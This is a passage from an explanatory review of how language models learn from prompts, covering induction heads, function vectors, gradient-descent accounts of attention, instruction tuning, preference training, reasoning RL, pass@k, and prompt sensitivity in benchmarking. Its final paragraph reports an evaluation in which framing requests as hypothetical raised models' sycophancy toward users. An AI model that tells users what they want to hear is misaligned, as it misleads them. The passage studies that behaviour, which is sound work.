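Other work confirms that induction heads matter for continuing a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial token sequences. With all induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. Those other heads were chosen at random, however, so unlike Yin and Steinhardt's work, this experiment did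 not separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

One mechanism may also develop into the other during training. In snapshots of the Pythia models taken throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

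### Gradient descent in a single pass

Developers train the network by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. According to the third proposal, a transformer processing a prompt does something equivalent to gradient descent on a small model that exists only in its activations. The transformer's own parameters stay fixed.

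The idea is easiest to see in linear regression. Let the demonstrations be pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), where each x is a vector and each y a number. The small model predicts y = w · x, and its loss is

L(w) = (1 / 2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is (1 / N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the gradient is −(1 / N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step against it, with step size η, gives

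w = (η / N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = (η / N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention without the softmax, so each value is multiplied directly by the match between key and query:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

If the fixed matrices produce the key kᵢ = xᵢ, the value vᵢ = (η / N) yᵢ and the query q = x, this output equals the prediction above. One attention head therefore gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, without explicitly computing w.

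For example, the points from the previous section have heights of 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, so the prediction at x = 3 is (η / 2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 15η. A step size of 0.4 gives 6, the correct height, while 0.1 gives only 1.5. The network's parameters fix η, so it is the same for every prompt, and a single step will usually miss the best fit, but further layers can perform more steps.

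This derivation shows what attention can compute, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, most of them with ten demonstrations. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with a step size tuned by training. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. In parallel, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) gave a more complicated construction in which one gradient step takes several layers. Its trained transformers matched gradient descent's performance, but von Oswald and colleagues note that training may not have found that construction.

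Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for linear regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) found a variant of gradient descent. According to Ott's summary in *Context Collapse* (2025), the best single layer rescales the gradient to suit how the inputs vary. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss to approach the best fit in fewer steps. Good predictions alone cannot settle this. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), for example, the inputs are vectors of 20 random numbers and the outputs follow an exact linear rule. The least-squares fit is therefore the best possible answer, and any method that reaches it will make the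 same predictions.

### Does this apply to language models?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that trained language models differ from the networks von Oswald and colleagues studied. In their main experiments, a network was trained only on regression problems, and each token contained both an input and its output. A language model learns from ordinary text, uses the softmax, and receives a review and its label as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues answered part of this objection by showing that early layers can learn to join inputs with their outputs, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

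The effect of demonstration order is another reason for doubt. The sum in the formula above is the same in any order, but Kossen and colleagues found that language models' predictions leaned towards the labelling in the second half of a prompt. A network that took a separate step for each demonstration could give later ones more influence, so this result is evidence only against the version that processes them all at once.

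*Learning without training* (2025) makes a more general claim, that context acts like a temporary change to the network's weights (parameters). The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Suppose attention passes the vector a to the next step when the model sees a question alone, and a + c when demonstrations come first. The next step multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W. Then

W(a + c) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wc)aᵀ / (a · a)

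Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and aᵀa = a · a, so the right-hand side reduces to Wa + Wc. This step therefore gives the same result with the demonstrations as it would without them if W were changed to W + ΔW. The change is temporary, since the stored parameters stay the same and ΔW is different for each prompt and token.

The equation is exact and needs no assumption about regression. But it also holds for a prompt of random words, so it cannot show that the model has learned anything useful from its context. The gradient-descent hypothesis is stronger because it predicts which change the demonstrations will cause.

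### Rules that the network represents but does not follow

All three proposals explain how information from the prompt could reach the answer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which that information reaches the network's activations but does not determine the output. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts containing either a rule, such as a required format, or evidence for a factual answer.

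Researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in what the rule required, and recorded the difference between the resulting activations. Adding this difference to a run with the altered rule restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases on average, compared with 15% for a difference taken from a mismatched rule. The models therefore represented the rule in a form that later layers could use. When the researchers removed the part of each attention output that came from the rule's tokens, the share of answers in the required format fell from 100% to less than 5%.

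The researchers then examined answers in which a model had broken a rule without any interference. They amplified the rule's contribution at the token where the answer went wrong, but even at 16 times its normal strength, the models never chose the required token. That token was typically about 2 million times less likely than the model's own choice before amplification, and still about 120,000 times less likely afterward. Mistakes about evidence were easier to correct. In those cases, the correct token was typically about 20 times less likely than the model's choice, and adding the evidence's contribution at double strength corrected 44% of the mistakes.

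So a rule can be present in the activations and still have too little influence on the next token. Something similar might explain why GPT-3 did not follow reversed labels and its accuracy fell to about 50%, though that experiment did not examine activations. The amplification results need some caution, because amplifying a contribution to 16 times its normal size may disrupt the network in other ways. The rules in the main tests were also passages in the prompt, and a rule that a model has to infer from demonstrations may behave differently.

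### What interventions have established

The evidence from large language models is strongest for function vectors. Adding one is often enough to make a model with up to 70 billion parameters perform a simple task. Disabling the attention heads that produce them lowers few-shot accuracy in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of these tests used about ten demonstrations and answers of about one word. Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector.

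Induction heads also exist in large models, and disabling them makes a model with 3 billion parameters worse at predicting artificial sequences. The claim that they account for most in-context learning has strong causal support only in small models made entirely of attention layers. Olsson and colleagues rate their causal evidence as medium for small models of the standard design, and they rely mainly on correlations for large models. Yin and Steinhardt's results are evidence against the claim for few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters.

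The evidence for a match with gradient descent comes from small networks trained on regression. To show the same match in a language model, researchers would need to find activations that act as w or its updates, alter them, and check that the answers change as gradient descent predicts.

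## What does further training add, and are examples still needed?

GPT-3 was a base model, and base models do not always answer requests. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old (Fortune, 2022). This is a reasonable prediction of text because such requests, like quiz questions, often come in lists. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page.

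Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models may also repeat a question, add background to it, or answer it in a disorganised way. Demonstrations help because they turn the prompt into a document in which answers follow questions. Since 2021, developers have mostly used post-training instead.

### Training on instructions

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test FLAN on one type of task, they instruction-tuned a version without any datasets of that type. For example, the version tested on entailment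 was tuned on translation and sentiment but not on entailment.

Without demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten of them it also beat GPT-3 given demonstrations. One of those ten was ANLI, the entailment test on which most GPT-3 models had scored no better than chance. The instructions mattered, because models fine-tuned on the same data without them did much worse on new tasks. But instruction tuning added little when the task already amounted to finishing a sentence. On seven such datasets, which tested common-sense reasoning and pronoun resolution, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

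Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. They asked other researchers to contribute prompts and encouraged them to vary the style. Their model, T0, had about a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3 but matched or beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 had not been trained on.

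The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the practice tasks used up their capacity. But T0 improved even with 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to their more varied prompts or to T5's pre-training, in which the model filled in missing text.

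### Training on human preferences

Most of those datasets have short answers that a program can mark, but OpenAI's customers wanted other things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted a set of prompts from the API and found that 45.6% asked for new text, such as a story, while only 3.5% asked for a classification. A story has no single correct version, but people can say which of two stories they prefer.

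The team hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard way to train one is to fit the scores to the formula

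P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.88. In the last step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The team used reinforcement learning to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

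However, people can prefer one model's output to another's even when the model isn't more capable. If GPT-3 responds to a request with another request, a much smaller model can be preferred just for attempting an answer. The fall from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given a better prompt suggests that some of InstructGPT's advantage came from this. The training also lowered scores on some standard tests, including SQuAD and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training into the last step.

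### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), these models' progress in mathematics and programming comes mainly from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write or rank answers, so developers can train on as many problems as they have solutions or tests for.

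The reward is either 1 or 0, so its average for one problem is p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model raised the average p on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%.

The method can only reinforce successes that the model already produces. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one success is close to zero, and the model will probably never find a solution to learn from. This is some reason to suspect that such training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

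### Does post-training create abilities or call them up?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The raters also tended to prefer it to a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

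OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already described InstructGPT's training in similar terms, as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 had but that users had trouble reaching through prompts. It reported that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training.

Lin and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 with its base model token by token. They had the chat model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the question and the answer so far. The chat model's token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Where the two models differed, the tokens often reflected style or caution, such as "However" or "sorry". The team then gave some untuned base models a prompt with general instructions and three carefully written examples. With this prompt, the base versions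 of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions in the team's tests.

The token counts make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. Suppose the base model gives ten of an answer's tokens a probability of 0.05 each. Even if it were certain to write all the others, its chance of producing the whole answer would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The gap is smaller in practice. Lin and colleagues found that the two models' predictions converged after the first few tokens, so a base model given a good opening can continue much as the chat model would.

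Reasoning tasks provide a more direct objection. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a base model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with copies fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either maths word problems or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific copies did far better on their tasks. Post-training can therefore do more than teach a model to respond like a chatbot. But a thousand worked solutions might also have helped the model use arithmetic it had learned in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ability was new.

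### What 256 attempts show about ability

Yue and colleagues tested reasoning models by giving them, and the models they started from, many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails 256 times in a row with probability 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.006. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is therefore about 0.99.

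With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

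| | p on problem A | p on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training has made the model much better at A, but it no longer produces the rare line of reasoning that solved B. Yue and colleagues found that trained models had more problems they nearly always solved, but also more they never solved. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what its trained version can do.

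With 256 attempts, a model might solve a problem by a lucky guess. The answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had solved seven problems with a success rate below 5%. One case was unclear, but the model had solved five of the other six by valid reasoning at least once. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it had done so for 24 out of 25. Luck therefore cannot explain most of the result, and in programming it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

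A high pass@256 shows that the base model writes a correct solution with some regularity, but the user still has to find it. Someone who asks once gets a correct answer 2% of the time, and someone who asks 256 times gets about five correct answers among 251 wrong ones and needs a way to tell them apart. A programmer with a set of tests can do this, but a student with a maths problem usually can't.

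Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of five such problems in a row, with no check on the result until the end. If the base model solves each problem with probability p = 0.02, it completes the task with probability 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion, and 256 attempts would hardly help. A model with p = 0.9 completes it 59% of the time. Training that only raised the success rate on short problems would therefore seem to have created an ability when the model was tested on the longer task.

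Yue and colleagues' results also do not apply to post-training in general. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. This model beat its base model at every number of attempts, and Yue and colleagues accept that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning itself extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, but left open whether much more training would change the outcome. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training with a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. Such claims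 are hard to establish because a problem that seems beyond the base model may be one it solves only rarely. If a model has probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users got some of the same effect by prompting. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it must get from the question to the result in a single pass. If it writes out the steps first, each step becomes part of the context, and later passes can build on it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write such steps by giving them demonstrations with worked solutions. Kojima and colleagues then showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could work without demonstrations.

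In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked two models how much water is left when someone mixes two fruit drinks and spills a litre of one. Llama 3.1 answered "16 liters" before working through the problem. It reached the correct figure of 15 in its working but still ended by confirming 16. Mathstral, which its developer had trained for mathematics, worked through the steps first and answered 15.

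### When worked examples make results worse

Testers continued to use worked examples as the standard way to measure mathematical ability. Pushkin and colleagues checked whether this still made sense for three 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and tried one to 16 examples, drawn at random from the dataset or from correct solutions the model itself had written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and each column that involves examples shows the best result.

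| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | The model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with examples from the dataset. Qwen scored only one point lower according to the paper's full results, although the paper's text gives the best score with dataset examples as 83.4%. Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, gained 13 points from the same kind of examples but slightly more from the five-word instruction.

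Pushkin and colleagues think that examples distract a model that can already reason, because it also has to imitate an unfamiliar style. Mathstral's results fit this explanation, since examples using its own solutions did far less harm than examples using the dataset's. However, the researchers tested only one set of school-level problems, and much larger models may behave differently.

They also found that examples can appear to improve reasoning when they only change the layout of the answer. Qwen's score rose from 3.0% with one dataset example in the prompt to 81.1% with 16. But the marking program accepted only answers in the dataset's format, and with one example, 96.5% of Qwen's answers did not follow it. When the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16. The additional examples had taught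 Qwen where to put the answer and slightly lowered its accuracy.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models, up to 72 billion parameters in size. All their prompts told the model to reason step by step. After they corrected a fault in how the usual software read the answers, strong models generally did at least as well without examples as with them. Even examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 brought little or no gain. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made no significant difference either, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples. Older models such as Llama 2 7B, and very small ones such as the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, still solved more problems with examples.

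### What examples are still good for

These results fit the distinction between recognising a task and learning one. A post-trained model can recognise a maths problem from the problem itself, so it does not need eight examples to identify the task. Examples remain useful when they contain information that neither the instruction nor the training supplies.

Examples can still help show the model what format to use, especially when the output is complex. They improved FLAN's results on every type of task, but most on tasks with long or elaborate answers, such as translation and turning data tables into sentences. For simple formats, an instruction may be enough. When Qwen's prompt contained a single example, adding a sentence about the answer format raised its score under the strict marking program from 3.0% to 83.3%.

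Private conventions are harder to put into words. Suppose a publisher shortens book titles in its own way for its catalogue. An editor could try to write down the rules, but showing the model a few titles with their shortened forms may be quicker and may settle cases the rules leave out. General post-training would not help, because the convention appears nowhere in the training data.

Examples also matter when the whole task is unfamiliar to the model, as when Gemini translated into Kalamang. In such cases, including hundreds of examples in the prompt can be worthwhile.

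## How much does the wording of a query change the result?

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score without changing how well the model does the task. For example, Qwen's score on school maths problems rose sharply when Pushkin and colleagues added a sentence about the answer format, mainly because the marking program could then read the answers. In other cases, new wording changes the answers themselves. Researchers call both effects prompt sensitivity and disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the marking.

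### Order, labels and format

Early studies used base models and few-shot prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to label new ones. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to the model's bias towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in the pre-training text. On a test with 14 equally common topics, for example, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

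These biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards one answer for every input, so Zhao and colleagues could partly undo them. They replaced the review with "N/A", which should make both labels equally likely, and found that with one prompt the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.618. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by the probability it got with "N/A", so with that prompt a review was labelled "positive" only if the model gave that label a probability above 0.618. Brown and colleagues had earlier made a similar correction using a bare "Answer:". Zhao and colleagues' correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

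Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that even after this correction, accuracy varied a lot with the order of the demonstrations. They tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest, so a good order for one model may be useless for another. The full-sized GPT-3's scores varied very little on film reviews (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) but much more on telling subjective sentences from objective ones (7.3 points). *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to find.

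In 2021 Webson and Pavlick found that irrelevant or misleading instructions could work as well as good ones, so a high score does not prove that a model followed its instructions. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues studied formatting, such as whether a prompt says "Question:" or "QUESTION-" and whether it labels the options with letters or numbers. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) cites their study among those showing that even spaces and punctuation can greatly change performance.

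### Marking that rejects correct answers

Post-training teaches models to handle many kinds of instruction, so it might make them less sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven post-trained models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates kept the question and options the same but varied the instructions, whether the options had letters or numbers, and how the model should state its choice. For example, one ended with "Response:", while another called for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option".

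The researchers scored the multiple-choice tests in two ways. The first compared the probabilities of the candidate answers. In the second, the model wrote a reply and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates by the first method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. By the second method, it averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005.

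Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers works well only if the model was about to give one of them. If a template leads it to begin with "I have chosen", the option letters may all be very unlikely as the next token, so that tiny differences in their probabilities decide the score.

Using the judge also made model rankings more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and averages about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Among four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still depended heavily on the template. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that simplified formulas before comparing them gave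 correlations as high as the language-model judge's, at about 0.96.

A lenient judge could make scores look steadier than they are, so three students also marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their verdicts mostly agreed with the judge's, though less so on questions about stories. But their marks also show variation that isn't visible in the average scores. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, while on GPQA only 52% did. This is a strict test, because even if each template independently had only a 5% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one, just 0.95¹² = 54% of the questions would be answered correctly under all 12. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from how testers mark the answers, and that the models themselves are fairly steady, but their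 evidence for this is much stronger for average scores than for answers to individual questions.

Seleznyov and colleagues also found that the scoring method changes how sensitive a model appears, but comparing probabilities gave steadier results for all eight open-weight models they tested. For the same Gemma 2 model, the standard deviation across formats was about 0.015 with probabilities and 0.16 with written answers. The results of the two studies probably differ because Seleznyov and colleagues included two demonstrations in each prompt, which showed the model what form its answer should take, and required written answers to match the expected text exactly. In both studies, then, the less stable method was the one more likely to penalize a model for giving its answer in an unexpected form.

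### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the multiple-choice questions themselves, which Hua and colleagues did not do. It tested six benchmarks with 15 kinds of change that should leave the correct answer the same. Some are word-level changes, such as typos, missing common words and extra spaces. Others pad each end of the text with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, add context such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal, or use GPT-4o to paraphrase the question. To check that the questions were still answerable, the researchers had a model examine 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes, and it flagged only five as having lost crucial information.

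Without any changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each lost, on average, under the most harmful change of each type. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) |
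| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) |
| Added context | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) |

Extra spaces lowered Opus's score the most, while typos lowered GPT-5's the most. The typos were frequent because the program gave each word a 50% chance of getting one. Choosing the worst change of each type also makes the losses look larger than those from a typical change. Padding with spaces or line breaks, for example, slightly improved Opus's score.

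Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because many testers use it that way, so its results may be worse than they would be with more reasoning. But more reasoning might not have made it much less sensitive to wording. When Opus wrote out a chain of thought, its average loss from some of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score behaviour from images and text, reports that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

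Romanou and colleagues' most quoted figure is a fall in average performance of up to about 21%. It comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score fell 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when they put quotation marks around the text. Part of the fall may be due to the scoring program, which accepted only answers inside a particular pair of tags. When the prompt also contained demonstrations, the quotation marks reduced the model's score to 10.7%. Guessing would give 20–25% on questions with four or five options, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

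A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. In prompts without demonstrations, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes, including typos and paraphrases, but only 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with line breaks.

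Some of the largest effects were on tasks with longer answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied damaged words from the prompt into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than five points from the same padding and gained almost 12 points from added context.

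### How much of the variation is due to wording?

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because the wording does not suit it. To separate these, Romanou and colleagues record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one, then split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

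The first part reflects difficulty and the second reflects wording. Suppose a model answers two questions under four wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between the two questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, is 0.0625. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%, of the total variance.

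In the actual tests, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Opus and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording only once. If a model answered question B at random, and was right half the time under any wording, the table could look the same. The share also depends on which wording changes the researchers chose, since harsher ones would raise it. It can be large even when wording hardly affects the score, because if a model gets almost every question right, there is little variance and a few changed answers can make up most of it.

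### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose the table had a question C, which the model got wrong under the first two wordings and right under the last two. The model's accuracy would then be two out of three under every wording. Hua and colleagues' standard deviation would be zero, while wording's share of the variance would be 75%, and both numbers would be correct. Someone who wants only the model's average score could ignore the wording, but it would determine whether the model answered question C correctly.

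The studies also changed prompts in different ways. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions without adding errors and left the question unchanged, while Romanou and colleagues also added typos and stray characters. Their results are closer for rewording without errors. The worst paraphrase lowered Opus's score by 0.4 points and those of the six open-weight models by at most 1.2 points each, though GPT-5 lost several points under all three paraphrasing methods. Some evidence suggests that rewording the question does more harm to small models. According to *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points, even though some wrong answers became right.

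A third difference is how the answers were marked. Romanou and colleagues relied on tags rather than a judge, so some of the losses they report may be correct answers in the wrong format. This is a plausible explanation for Llama's collapse under quotation marks, but a less convincing one for Opus's losses from word-level changes, because typos in a question should not stop a capable model from following a separate instruction about tags. Having a judge mark the same answers would help settle this.

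For a clean prompt and a strong model, changes in format usually move the average score by only a few points. Seleznyov and colleagues tried ten formats on each of ten tasks. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen2.5 7B. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still had gaps of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

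### Questions about beliefs and behaviour

Many tests of a model's opinions or behaviour have no correct answer to check against. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that sensitivity to wording follows different patterns for factual questions and questions about beliefs. Reordering the answer options reduced consistency the most.

In mid-2026 a small team spent five days studying alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. They rewrote seven prompts in 26 ways to test 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results were inconsistent, except that presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. More capable models were not clearly less sensitive to wording, and changes in tone did not have clearly larger effects than typos.

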